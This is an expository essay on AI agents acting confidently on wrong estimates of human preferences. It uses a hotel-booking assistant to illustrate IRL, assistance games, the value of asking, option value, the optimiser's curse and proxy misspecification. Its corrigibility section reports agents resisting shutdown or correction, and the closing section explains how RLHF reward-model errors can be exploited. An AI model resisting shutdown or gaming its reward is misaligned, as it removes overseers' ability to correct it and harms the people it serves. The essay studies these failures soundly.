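# Acting Confidently on a Wrong Model of Human Preferences

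## Acting on a guess about what someone wants

An AI system that works for a person has to act on an estimate of what that person wants, and the estimate can be wrong. People rarely state their preferences in full, and on many points they couldn't if they tried, so the system infers the rest from what they have said and done. Its designers have to decide when it should take the action the estimate ranks best, and when it should check first, take a smaller action, or do nothing.

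*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Neth's version, a person named Alice has an AI assistant that can book her into an expensive hotel, but she has never told it whether she would like that. Suppose it has her past bookings, her calendar and a few complaints about a motel with thin walls. It has to judge from these whether the room is worth the money to her.

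Researchers describe Alice's side of this with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. ("Utility function" means the same here.) Hers might give a positive number to a night in the expensive hotel, a larger one to a cheap hotel near her meeting, and zero to no booking at all. The assistant, or agent in the usual vocabulary, has no direct access to that function. It has an estimate, and in the Bayesian treatment that much of this work adopts, the estimate takes the form of a belief: a set of candidate reward functions with a probability on each. The belief it starts from, perhaps drawn from travellers in general, is its prior. Once it has taken Alice's behaviour into account it has a posterior. With θ standing for a candidate reward function, Bayes' rule links the two:

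P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

A candidate gains probability to the extent that it would have made Alice's behaviour likely. The spread that remains is the agent's reward uncertainty.

A narrow posterior can still be wrong. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If the assistant is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the bookings it rated 90 per cent likely to please will please. If only six in ten do, the assistant is overconfident and its beliefs are too narrow. Misspecification is an error in the assumptions behind the estimate, and it can enter the formula in two places. First, P(θ) covers only the candidates that the designers or the training supplied. If all of them score hotels on price, stars and location, but Alice cares most about a window that opens, no amount of data will bring the posterior to the truth. Second, P(behaviour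 | θ) describes how people with given preferences choose, and that description can be false. For example, it may treat every hotel in Alice's history as her own choice when her employer picked them all.

### Three ways to get the booking wrong

The assistant may not know what will happen, such as whether builders will start work next door on Tuesday or whether the flight will land in time for Alice to use the room. Recent reviews and a timetable help with that, and Alice probably knows no more than the assistant does. In another case, the assistant may know exactly what the stay will be like but not whether Alice wants it at that price. Reviews don't help with this, but Alice can easily answer if asked.

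The assistant may instead be sure of something false. Suppose it has seen five years of expensive bookings that reflected her employer's taste and mistaken that taste for Alice's. It is now confident that she loves luxury, so it calculates that it has no reason to ask her. From the outside, it looks just like an assistant that knows Alice well. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives a similar example from chess. A player who loses a game must have made a losing move, and a machine that saw the move and assumed the player was perfectly rational might well conclude that the player preferred to lose.

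An agent that represents its uncertainty about what someone wants can take it into account and act more carefully. But the agent can't account for an error that its model has no way to represent, so it stays confident and wrong.

Russell recounts that in the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that machines must reason with imperfect knowledge of the world and of what their actions will do, but continued to assume that machines know the goal perfectly. This assumption works well for puzzles and games but poorly for medical treatment, where the wishes of the patient, family, doctors and insurers are unknown at the start of each case.

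If an agent can learn nothing more about the objective before it acts, it can replace its candidate reward functions with their average and do just as well in expectation. An assistant with no way to reach Alice therefore loses nothing in expectation by treating the average as her real taste. The replacement is no longer valid once the assistant can get more evidence, because the average gives the hotel a single value and leaves out the possibility that a message to Alice might show that value to be far off.

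### Reading preferences off behaviour

The standard technique for inferring preferences from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards and learns behaviour that earns more of them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked on the reverse problem of finding the reward function optimised by behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studied these questions as a doctoral student at Berkeley, described IRL to the podcast host Daniel Filan as the opposite of planning, since a planner turns a reward function into a sequence of actions and IRL does the reverse.

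Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that gives every outcome zero, under which all behaviour is equally good. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. Alice's expensive bookings could reflect a love of luxury, a need for quiet, or a habit of staying wherever the conference is.

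*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a toy example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. The reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot doesn't know its value. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely, so its average is 1/2. Under that belief, making 50 of each has an expected reward of 50, while making 90 of one item has an expected reward of only 45.

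Now suppose the robot assumes that the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. The person makes two staples. The robot's posterior for θ is then uniform from 0 to 1/3, and its average falls to 1/6. The robot makes 90 staples, because they are worth 75 against 50 for the mixed batch.

The robot's inference depends on the rule it assumes the person follows. Consider a person whose θ is 0.49, almost indifferent, who just makes whatever she values most at that moment. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so she makes two staples. The robot's posterior now excludes her true θ, and the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. Before observing her, it would have made the mixed batch, which is worth 50 to her.

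Many inverse reinforcement learning methods relax the assumption that people always choose what they most prefer. They treat people as noisily rational, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this model, a chess blunder doesn't prove that the player wanted to lose. The model accounts for random mistakes, but not for cases where an employer chooses the person's actions.

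### What an assistance game adds

Even with perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a robot that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would act strangely. If it inferred from a person's behaviour in the morning that they wanted coffee, it would get coffee for itself. In the version Hadfield-Menell gave Filan, it would watch someone's morning routine and then wash its own face. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's objective, so that it has their coffee ready while they wash.

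A deeper defect of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that it assumes people act as if no machine were there. People who know that a machine is learning from them behave differently. When making coffee, for example, they explain the steps and show the machine where the spare coffee is, even though this is not an efficient way to make a cup.

An assistance game builds in both corrections. In this model, the agent and the person share one reward function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL; Hadfield-Menell now treats CIRL as the simplest member of a wider family of assistance games. At the start, a state of the world *s* and a value of θ are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. The person sees θ and the agent does not. In each round, both players see the current state, act,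 see what the other did, and receive the same reward R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *a*ᴴ is the person's action and *a*ᴿ the agent's. The state then changes, with probabilities that depend on both actions. Each player tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted.

The same function scores both players, so the person has reason to teach and the agent has reason to learn, though neither aim is in the rules. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that *cooperative* refers to the person's incentive to behave informatively. In the office-supply game, the nearly indifferent person does better to make one of each, because she loses 0.02 in her own round and gains 4.1 in the robot's. Economists study a similar relation between employer and employee. Unlike an employee, the agent in an assistance game has no interests of its own, so whatever it does against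 the person's wishes comes from missing information.

That is an idealisation. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that building a current system as the solution to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce the largest risks. Neth grants that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

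Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates three principles that *Human Compatible* had proposed for machines of this kind:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean a ranking of lotteries over complete futures, so preferring a hotel is shorthand for preferring a life that includes staying there. His definition of behaviour includes choices, commands, inaction, permissions, artefacts and social structures. The principles don't specify whose preferences count when people's preferences conflict, or which version of a person the machine should serve if her preferences change. Russell lists both problems as unsolved, and the basic assistance game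 avoids them by assuming one person with fixed preferences.

### From Turing's remark to the off-switch game

As early as 1951, Alan Turing imagined in a radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought that humans would still feel humbled as a species. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal is likely to have staying in operation as a subgoal, because it achieves nothing when it is off. If so, people might find it harder to turn off the power as Turing imagined.

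In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues turned the worry into a formal problem. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter or shut it down, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and creates only agents that are also corrigible. Their shutdown problem is a simplified version. An agent acts, the programmers either press a button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The task is to write a utility function under which the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job. Rewarding the agent for shutting down is an obvious method, but the agent gains by blocking the button if the reward is too small and by provoking someone to press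 it if the reward is too large.

Soares and colleagues also considered an agent that is uncertain about its utility function, but they doubted that this uncertainty would help much. Suppose its goal is the internal satisfaction of all humans. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would have reason to find out, but they would still expect it to resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The agent is uncertain about how best to meet the programmers' mistaken definition of its goal, but not about the definition itself.

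The Berkeley group developed the role of uncertainty further in *The Off-Switch Game*, a companion to the CIRL paper by the same four researchers. Both papers first appeared in 2016, and the companion reached a conference in 2017. In it, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) start from Turing's remark and compare their model with the shutdown problem. Their agent aims at value for a person and treats her use of the off switch as evidence about that value. A power cut caused by lightning would not be such evidence. The agent can act at once and bypass her, propose an action and wait while she allows it or switches the agent off, or switch itself off. The researchers argue that uncertainty about the reward can give such an agent a reason to wait for her.

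### Asking, doing less, doing nothing

Acting confidently means taking the action that ranks best under the current estimate of what someone wants, without asking them or allowing for correction. For example, Alice's assistant pays for the room without checking with her first.

The assistant could ask Alice instead. The off-switch game models one form of asking, deference, in which the assistant proposes the booking and Alice's yes or no decides whether it happens. This takes some of her attention, and the decision is only as good as her answer.

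The agent could choose a milder action that does less damage if its estimate is wrong, such as booking a room with free cancellation or a plainer hotel that few people hate. The off-switch game doesn't include such an action. Russell points to other work on "minimally invasive" behaviour, in which an agent avoids changing features of the world when it doesn't know how much the person values them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a retailer whose customer reports a defective product. The retailer can refund the money immediately, refuse a refund, or ask for the product back and inspect it. Inspection commits the retailer to less than a refund does, but it gives an agent new information only about the product, not about what the retailer wants.

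The assistant could also do nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give that outcome a value of zero by convention, as a baseline for the other outcomes, but doing nothing can still turn out badly. If Alice lands at midnight in a city with no rooms left, she is worse off than she would have been in either hotel.

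## What it costs to act without asking

An agent can act boldly even when it doesn't know what someone wants. Suppose Alice's assistant can't reach her and must either book the expensive hotel or do nothing, which is worth 0 to her. In one version, the assistant is certain that the booking is worth 10. In another, it thinks any value from −40 to 60 is equally likely. In a third, the range is −990 to 1,010. The average is 10 in all three, so an assistant that maximises expected reward always books the room, even though in the third version it believes there is an almost even chance that this will leave Alice worse off.

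The same result holds for long sequences of actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gives a short proof, adapted from a 2007 result in Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Let J_R(π) be the total discounted reward that the policy earns on average if R is the true reward function, and let R̄ be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Then

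E[J_R(π)] = J_R̄(π)

The two sides are equal because the total is a sum of rewards over the situations the policy leads to, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The best policy for the average reward function is therefore also the best on average across the candidates. But the proof requires that the policy lead to the same situations whichever candidate is true, which happens only if the agent learns nothing about which one is true. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore prove their version for the last phase of the office-supply game, when the robot works alone and gets no more evidence about θ.

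### The average and the likeliest guess

Averaging over the candidates is still safer than treating the most likely one as the truth. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −100. The most likely value is +10, so an agent that relies on that value alone will act. An agent that averages gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23 and does nothing. It would act only if it were more than about 91 per cent sure of the +10.

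An agent can be almost certain of its guess and still do badly by acting on it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) shows this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between "stay", which always earns 0, and "switch". With probability 1 − ε, switching earns 1 every time; otherwise it loses *c* every time. "Always switch" is thus the best policy with probability 1 − ε, but it earns an average of (1 − ε) − ε*c* per step, which is negative once *c* is larger than 1/ε − 1. If ε is 1 per cent and *c* is 199, always switching loses an average of 1 per step, twice as much as flipping a coin at each step.

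Some early methods of inverse reinforcement learning also discard the alternatives. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe them, these methods find the reward functions consistent with a person's behaviour, then use a rule of thumb to select one. A planner that receives only the selected function cannot take into account how bad the results of its actions could be under the others.

Averaging protects the person only if the agent's probabilities are about right. If the agent puts the chance of the −100 outcome at 5 per cent when the true chance is 30 per cent, it calculates an average of 4.5 and acts, but the true average is −23.

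If the agent in this example can ask, asking is better than either acting without asking or doing nothing. With a truthful answer, it would get the +10 in seven cases out of ten and avoid the −100 in the other three, for an average of 7.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent which maximises expected utility should never expect to lose by looking at free information before it decides. *The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms) reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the result in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

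Suppose the agent can choose one of several actions *a* now, or first learn which of several results *e*₁, *e*₂, … has occurred. Writing U(*a*) for the utility of an action, the theorem is

Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) · maxₐ E[U(*a*) | *e*ₖ] ≥ maxₐ E[U(*a*)]

The right side is the value of choosing now. The left side is the value of choosing after learning the result, averaged over the results the agent thinks it might see. An agent that waits can pick the best action for each result instead of one action for all of them. It can still pick the action it would have taken anyway, so it can't expect to do worse by waiting. The difference between the two sides is the value of information.

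The difference is zero when every possible result would lead to the same action. Alice's assistant might be very unsure whether she cares about breakfast, but if it would book the same hotel either way, finding out would not improve this decision.

The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its choice of action is not evidence about the state of the world. Agents that follow other rules, such as giving extra weight to the worst case, sometimes have reason to refuse free information. The theorem also assumes that the information is free in a strong sense, meaning that getting it does not change the options or what they are worth. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, which leaves it useless when it is needed. In Alice's case, Neth notes that the assistant's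 proposal might change what she wants.

Good's proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then take the action that ranks best. In Skyrms's counterexample, a prisoner expects a captor to implant a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he has good reason not to look at the result. Neth thinks that real AI agents will lack this certainty, since exact updating takes too much computation in general and an advanced agent would know that its updating can go wrong. An agent that gives any probability to such failures will do better in some situations to refuse free information.

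However, the theorem doesn't require a clear answer. Alice might reply "sounds nice, I suppose", which makes it more likely, but not certain, that she wants the room. Skyrms describes an extension by Paul Graves that covers such evidence. The agent only needs to regard the coming change in its beliefs as real learning. This means that, on the supposition that the answer will leave it 80 per cent confident of something, it already gives that thing an 80 per cent chance. Even an answer that may be false has some value to an agent that knows how far to trust it, though it is riskier to let such an answer settle the decision.

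The agent uses its own current probabilities to work out which answers it might get and how much each would help. If those probabilities are wrong, it can follow the theorem exactly and still misjudge how useful a question would be.

### What a question to Alice is worth

Russell's hotel case, with Neth's numbers, shows how large the mistake can be. The assistant believes that the value of the booking to Alice is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60. If it books without asking, the expected value is 10. If it asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes because the value is positive, and the average value in those cases is 30. If she says no, she gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

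The same 8 comes from looking only at the bookings Alice would have refused. They make up 40 per cent of the possibilities and would have cost her 20 each on average. A question protects her from those losses and changes nothing when she would have said yes. When the value is uniform from −*m* to *n*, and *n* is larger than *m*, the gain is

*m*² / 2(*m* + *n*)

Neth also considers an assistant that believes the value is uniform between −10 and 90, and so is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the room. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, as Good's theorem implies, but the gain has fallen to 0.5, a sixteenth of what it was in the previous case, while the worst case is a quarter as bad.

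Now suppose that an overconfident assistant believes the booking's value to Alice lies between −10 and 90, when the evidence supports only −40 to 60. Suppose also that interrupting Alice lowers her payoff by 2. The assistant calculates that asking would gain 0.5 and lose 2, so it books without asking. It expects booking to be worth 40, but the true expected value is 10. Asking first would have been worth 18 − 2 = 16, so the assistant forgoes 6 in expected value.

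How much the overconfidence costs depends on the price of the question:

| Cost of asking | Well-calibrated assistant | Overconfident assistant | Value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | asks | asks | 0 |
| 2 | asks | books | 6 |
| 5 | asks | books | 3 |
| 10 | books | books | 0 |

Overconfidence does harm only when the burden of a question is between 0.5 and 8. Below that range, even the overconfident assistant asks, and above it, both assistants are right to book without asking. The harm is greatest just above 0.5, where the overconfident assistant passes up a gain of almost 7.5 to save the person a trivial interruption.

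An assistant can also be too doubtful. If the correct range is −10 to 90 but the assistant believes it is −40 to 60, it asks, which subtracts 2, and ends up with 38.5 instead of 40, a loss of 1.5. A truthful answer never has negative value under Good's assumptions, so an unnecessary question can't lose more than the deduction for asking it. The loss from a missing question has no such limit, because it grows with the harm the question would have prevented. This is a reason to err on the side of asking when stakes are high, though an assistant that asks too often will make Alice bear the deduction many times.

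A belief can have the right average and still make the agent too confident. An assistant that thinks the booking is worth between 0 and 20 has an average estimate of 10, the same as for the correct range from −40 to 60. If it couldn't reach Alice, it would do just as well as an assistant with the correct belief. But because it sees no chance that she would refuse, it puts the value of a question at zero and won't accept even a small loss to ask one. Designers who test an agent only on decisions it makes without help would miss this error.

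Today's language-model agents don't supply very reliable confidence figures for such calculations. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and combining all the steps into one figure hid overconfidence late in the runs. The experiments measured confidence about getting a task right, not about what someone wants. The researchers also argue that a system deciding whether to step in needs to know whether doing so would change the outcome, not just how likely the run is to fail. Similarly, under Good's theorem, asking a question has value only if the answer could change what the agent does.

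### When an agent should ask

A question takes time as well as attention. Let *c* be the cost of asking, and let δ be a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a choice made later. The agent should ask only if

δ · E[maxₐ E(U(*a*) | answer)] − *c* > maxₐ E[U(*a*)]

The left side is the value of choosing after the answer, discounted for the delay, minus the cost of asking, and the right side is the value of choosing now. In the hotel case, with the correct range of −40 to 60, the condition becomes 18δ − *c* > 10.

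Suppose the only drawback to asking is delay, because Alice is on a plane and there is an even chance that the room will be gone when she lands. If losing it leaves her with 0, then δ is 0.5 and asking is worth 9. The assistant should book now, even though it estimates a 40 per cent chance that she won't like the room. If the chance of losing the room is only one in ten, asking is worth 16.2 and the assistant should wait for her.

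If an assistant correctly believes the range is −10 to 90, a much shorter delay is enough to justify booking without asking. Asking adds only 0.5 to a choice already worth 40, so the assistant should book at once if the delay would take more than about 1.2 per cent off the value. Someone who saw only the booking couldn't tell whether this assistant was well informed or had made the overconfident mistake.

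Low stakes also favour acting without asking. If the assistant is ordering Alice's lunch and the order's value to her runs from −4 to 6, asking gains 0.8, a tenth of what it gains for the hotel. The interruption takes away 2 in both cases, so the assistant should ask about the room but not about the lunch.

The assistant should also book without asking if doing nothing would be bad enough. If a night without a room is worth −50 to Alice, she will accept a booking worth anywhere from −40 to 60 to her. Asking has no value because her answer can't change the decision, even though the assistant is just as uncertain about her taste as before.

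Businesses face a similar choice when they can invest now or wait. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) describes a firm that can build a factory now or wait one period, until it knows the price of its product. The firm compares the expected profit from building now with the discounted expected value of deciding next period. A factory that would make money on average can still be worth postponing, because a firm that waits can skip the investment if the price falls.

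### Choices that nobody can take back

An agent that can reverse an action with little loss can act first and learn afterwards. If the assistant could cancel the booking for free, it could reserve the room at once, ask Alice when she landed, and cancel if she said no. It would get the full 18 without risking the room. Even if the refundable rate cost her an extra 3, this would be worth 15, compared with 10 for a booking that she can't cancel and 9 for waiting with an even chance of losing the room.

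In the 1970s, economists asked how governments should decide on projects that destroy something permanently. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced quasi-option value, the value of the information a decision maker gains by delaying an irreversible step. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined a planned ring road around Paris that would have run through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their expected values choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because they ignore what they would learn by waiting a few years.

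Fisher restates the argument with a piece of land and two periods. A planner can develop the land now or leave it alone. Nobody can undo development, and at the start of the second period the planner finds out what each use of the land is worth. Write *D* for the second-period benefit of development and *P* for that of preservation. If the planner develops now, the second period brings *D* whatever the planner learns, so the expected value E[*D*] is all that matters. If the planner waits, the second period brings whichever of *D* and *P* turns out to be larger. A planner who uses expected values throughout misses the difference:

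E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]) ≥ 0

This is the option value. It has the same form as the gain in Good's theorem, and only a decision that leaves the choice open has it.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest for two periods is worth 320 if the information proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it for farmland is worth 140. A planner who waits to find out whether the information is valuable can get 320 if it is and 140 if it isn't, an average of 230 at even odds. Committing to preserve the forest for both periods averages only 190. Clearing it at once is worth more than that commitment but less than waiting, so a planner who didn't consider waiting would clear the forest and miss the best option.

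It is less clear how much option value matters in practice, and the OECD found few estimates. Bulte and colleagues calculated in 2002 that it justified keeping more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right. Corrigan and colleagues found a much larger effect when they surveyed 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa. The amount respondents would have given up by committing before they could learn more came to over 75 per cent of what they were willing to pay on average. The Costa Rican result suggests that if an agent's estimate of the benefits is far off, an accurate allowance for waiting won't help much.

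Waiting is useful only if the agent learns something from it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. But time alone doesn't reveal some preferences. If Alice has never stayed in an expensive hotel, she may not know whether she would like it, and asking her again next month won't help. Staying one night might, so the best choice could be a small trial of one night before committing her to a week. The simple model also allows only all-or-nothing development, and its conclusion doesn't always hold when the planner can choose how much to develop.

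Delay can also do irreversible damage. The OECD gives the example of global warming. If governments put off action until the science improves, they avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. An assistant that waits for Alice's reply while the last train leaves has also made an irreversible choice, which we would miss if we counted only its actions as risky.

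Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, bring option value into an assistance game. The person tells the agent the true reward function at some random moment, and until then the agent learns nothing about it. They compare this to an empty restaurant, where the staff don't know what the next customer will order and prepare for a range of dishes. If the chance of hearing the truth is *p* at each step, the agent does best before it hears by acting as though each state *s* had the reward

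(1 − *p*) · R̄(*s*) + *p* · E[V_R(*s*)]

and by discounting later rewards more heavily when *p* is large. V_R(*s*) is the most the agent could achieve from that state if R were the true reward function. One part of the sum favours states that are good on average under the current belief, and the other favours states from which the agent could still do well under many different reward functions. In one of their test environments, for instance, an agent on its way to a goal can push a crate into a corner and never get it out. This lowers the second part if some candidate reward functions need the crate elsewhere.

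As the expected wait for the truth grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise the average, just like the assistant that can't reach Alice. If the agent expects a correction, the same uncertainty gives it a reason to avoid damage it couldn't repair. In this model, the agent can't affect when or whether the person speaks. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares an environment with people and values its own ability to pursue many goals might prevent them from correcting it.

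## Why harder optimisation makes a wrong estimate more harmful

So far Alice's assistant has had only one or two hotels to consider. A real assistant would score hundreds and book the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the hotel's true value to her plus an error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The top hotel probably ranks first partly because it suits her and partly because the assistant has overrated it. The more hotels the assistant compares, the more it is likely to have overrated the one it books.

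### The optimiser's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Suppose each estimate is unbiased, meaning that for any one option it is right on average. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is really best. Writing *x* for an estimate and *v* for a true value,

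*x*_A − *v*_A ≥ *x*_A − *v*_B ≥ *x*_B − *v*_B

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than B, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than A. The right side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The left side, which is the disappointment of whoever chose A, therefore averages zero or more.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, every option is worth 0 and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this last figure from 0.22, which came from a faulty simulation. Errors that all the options share don't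 affect the choice, so an assistant that overrates every hotel by the same amount still picks the same hotel.

Now let the true values vary too. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the best-looking of ten hotels has an average score of 1.41 × 1.54, or about 2.2. Its expected true value is

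E[*v* | *x*] = *x* · Var(*v*) / (Var(*v*) + Var(error)) = *x* / 2

The hotel appears to be worth 2.2 and delivers 1.1. The best-looking of 100 hotels appears to be worth 3.5 and delivers 1.8.

Search still helps in this case. A hotel picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and comparing 100 hotels is better than comparing ten. The disappointment also grows, from 1.1 to 1.8, but an assistant that knows the two variances can remove it by halving every score. This is Smith and Winkler's remedy of ranking the options by their posterior means instead of their raw estimates.

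Halving every score can change what the assistant should do, even though it leaves the order of the hotels unchanged. Suppose Alice's usual hotel is known to be worth 1.5. A new hotel with a score of 2.2 looks better, but its expected value is 1.1, so the assistant should book the usual one. If some scores are less reliable than others, they should be shrunk by more, which can also change the order. A score of 3 whose error has variance 3 shrinks to 0.75, while a score of 2 whose error has variance 1 shrinks to 1.

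Ben-Haim objects that the remedy requires someone to supply the probability distributions. An assistant that thought its errors had a variance of 0.1, when the true variance was 1, would shrink its estimate of 2.2 only to 2.0 and still book the new hotel.

### When the score leaves things out

In the examples above, each hotel has a fixed error, and searching only determines which error Alice gets. An agent that acts on the world can also widen the gap between its score and her preferences. Researchers call such a score a proxy, meaning a measurable or learned reward that an agent optimises in place of what the person wants.

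In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that maximises a proxy for what a person values. The world has *L* attributes, and the person is better off with more of any of them, but the proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts. This may be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that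 good is closed and bounded.) The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy counts and whichever algorithm the robot uses.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Suppose the assistant divides a fixed budget between luxury, *x*, and quiet, *y*, on scales where *x* + *y* cannot exceed 0. The value to Alice is 4 − e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*), so the more she has of either, the less she gains from an increase in it. The assistant's proxy counts only luxury.

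| Luxury | Quiet | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −2 | −3.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −16.1 |

The proxy improves in every row. Alice gains at first because she started with too little luxury. Someone who checked the assistant's work at that stage would conclude that the proxy was good. If building rules prevented quiet from falling below −1, Alice would end up as well off as when she started.

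Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers choose.

Shrinking the scores doesn't help here, because nothing in the assistant's model represents quiet. The assistant could halve its estimate of every luxury hotel and still prefer more luxury to less. Leaving out a feature like this can also distort what an agent infers from a person's orders.

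### When a few errors are very large

The optimiser's curse is mild when errors are normally distributed, because very large errors are extremely rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*.

Suppose the true values of hotels still follow a standard normal distribution, but the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³ when *x* is at least 1. If the errors were normal, we would expect a hotel that scores 10 to have a true value of about 5. With the heavy-tailed errors, one hotel in a thousand has an error above 10, while only about one in 3.5 million has a true value above 5. Almost every hotel that scores 10 is therefore an ordinary hotel with a very large error.

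Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for options that score above some threshold. If errors are independent of true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of these options back to the average of all options. If the errors have light enough tails and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of these options instead grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

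Kwa and colleagues are mainly concerned with a safeguard used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then train a language model to write responses that score highly. They usually reduce the score by a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the language model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence, while its responses have no more true value than the original model's.

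To construct such a model, they give the responses that score above *t* a total probability of *c*/*t*. These responses add at least about *c* to the average score however large *t* is, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. Training won't necessarily find this solution, and Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true value might grow too.

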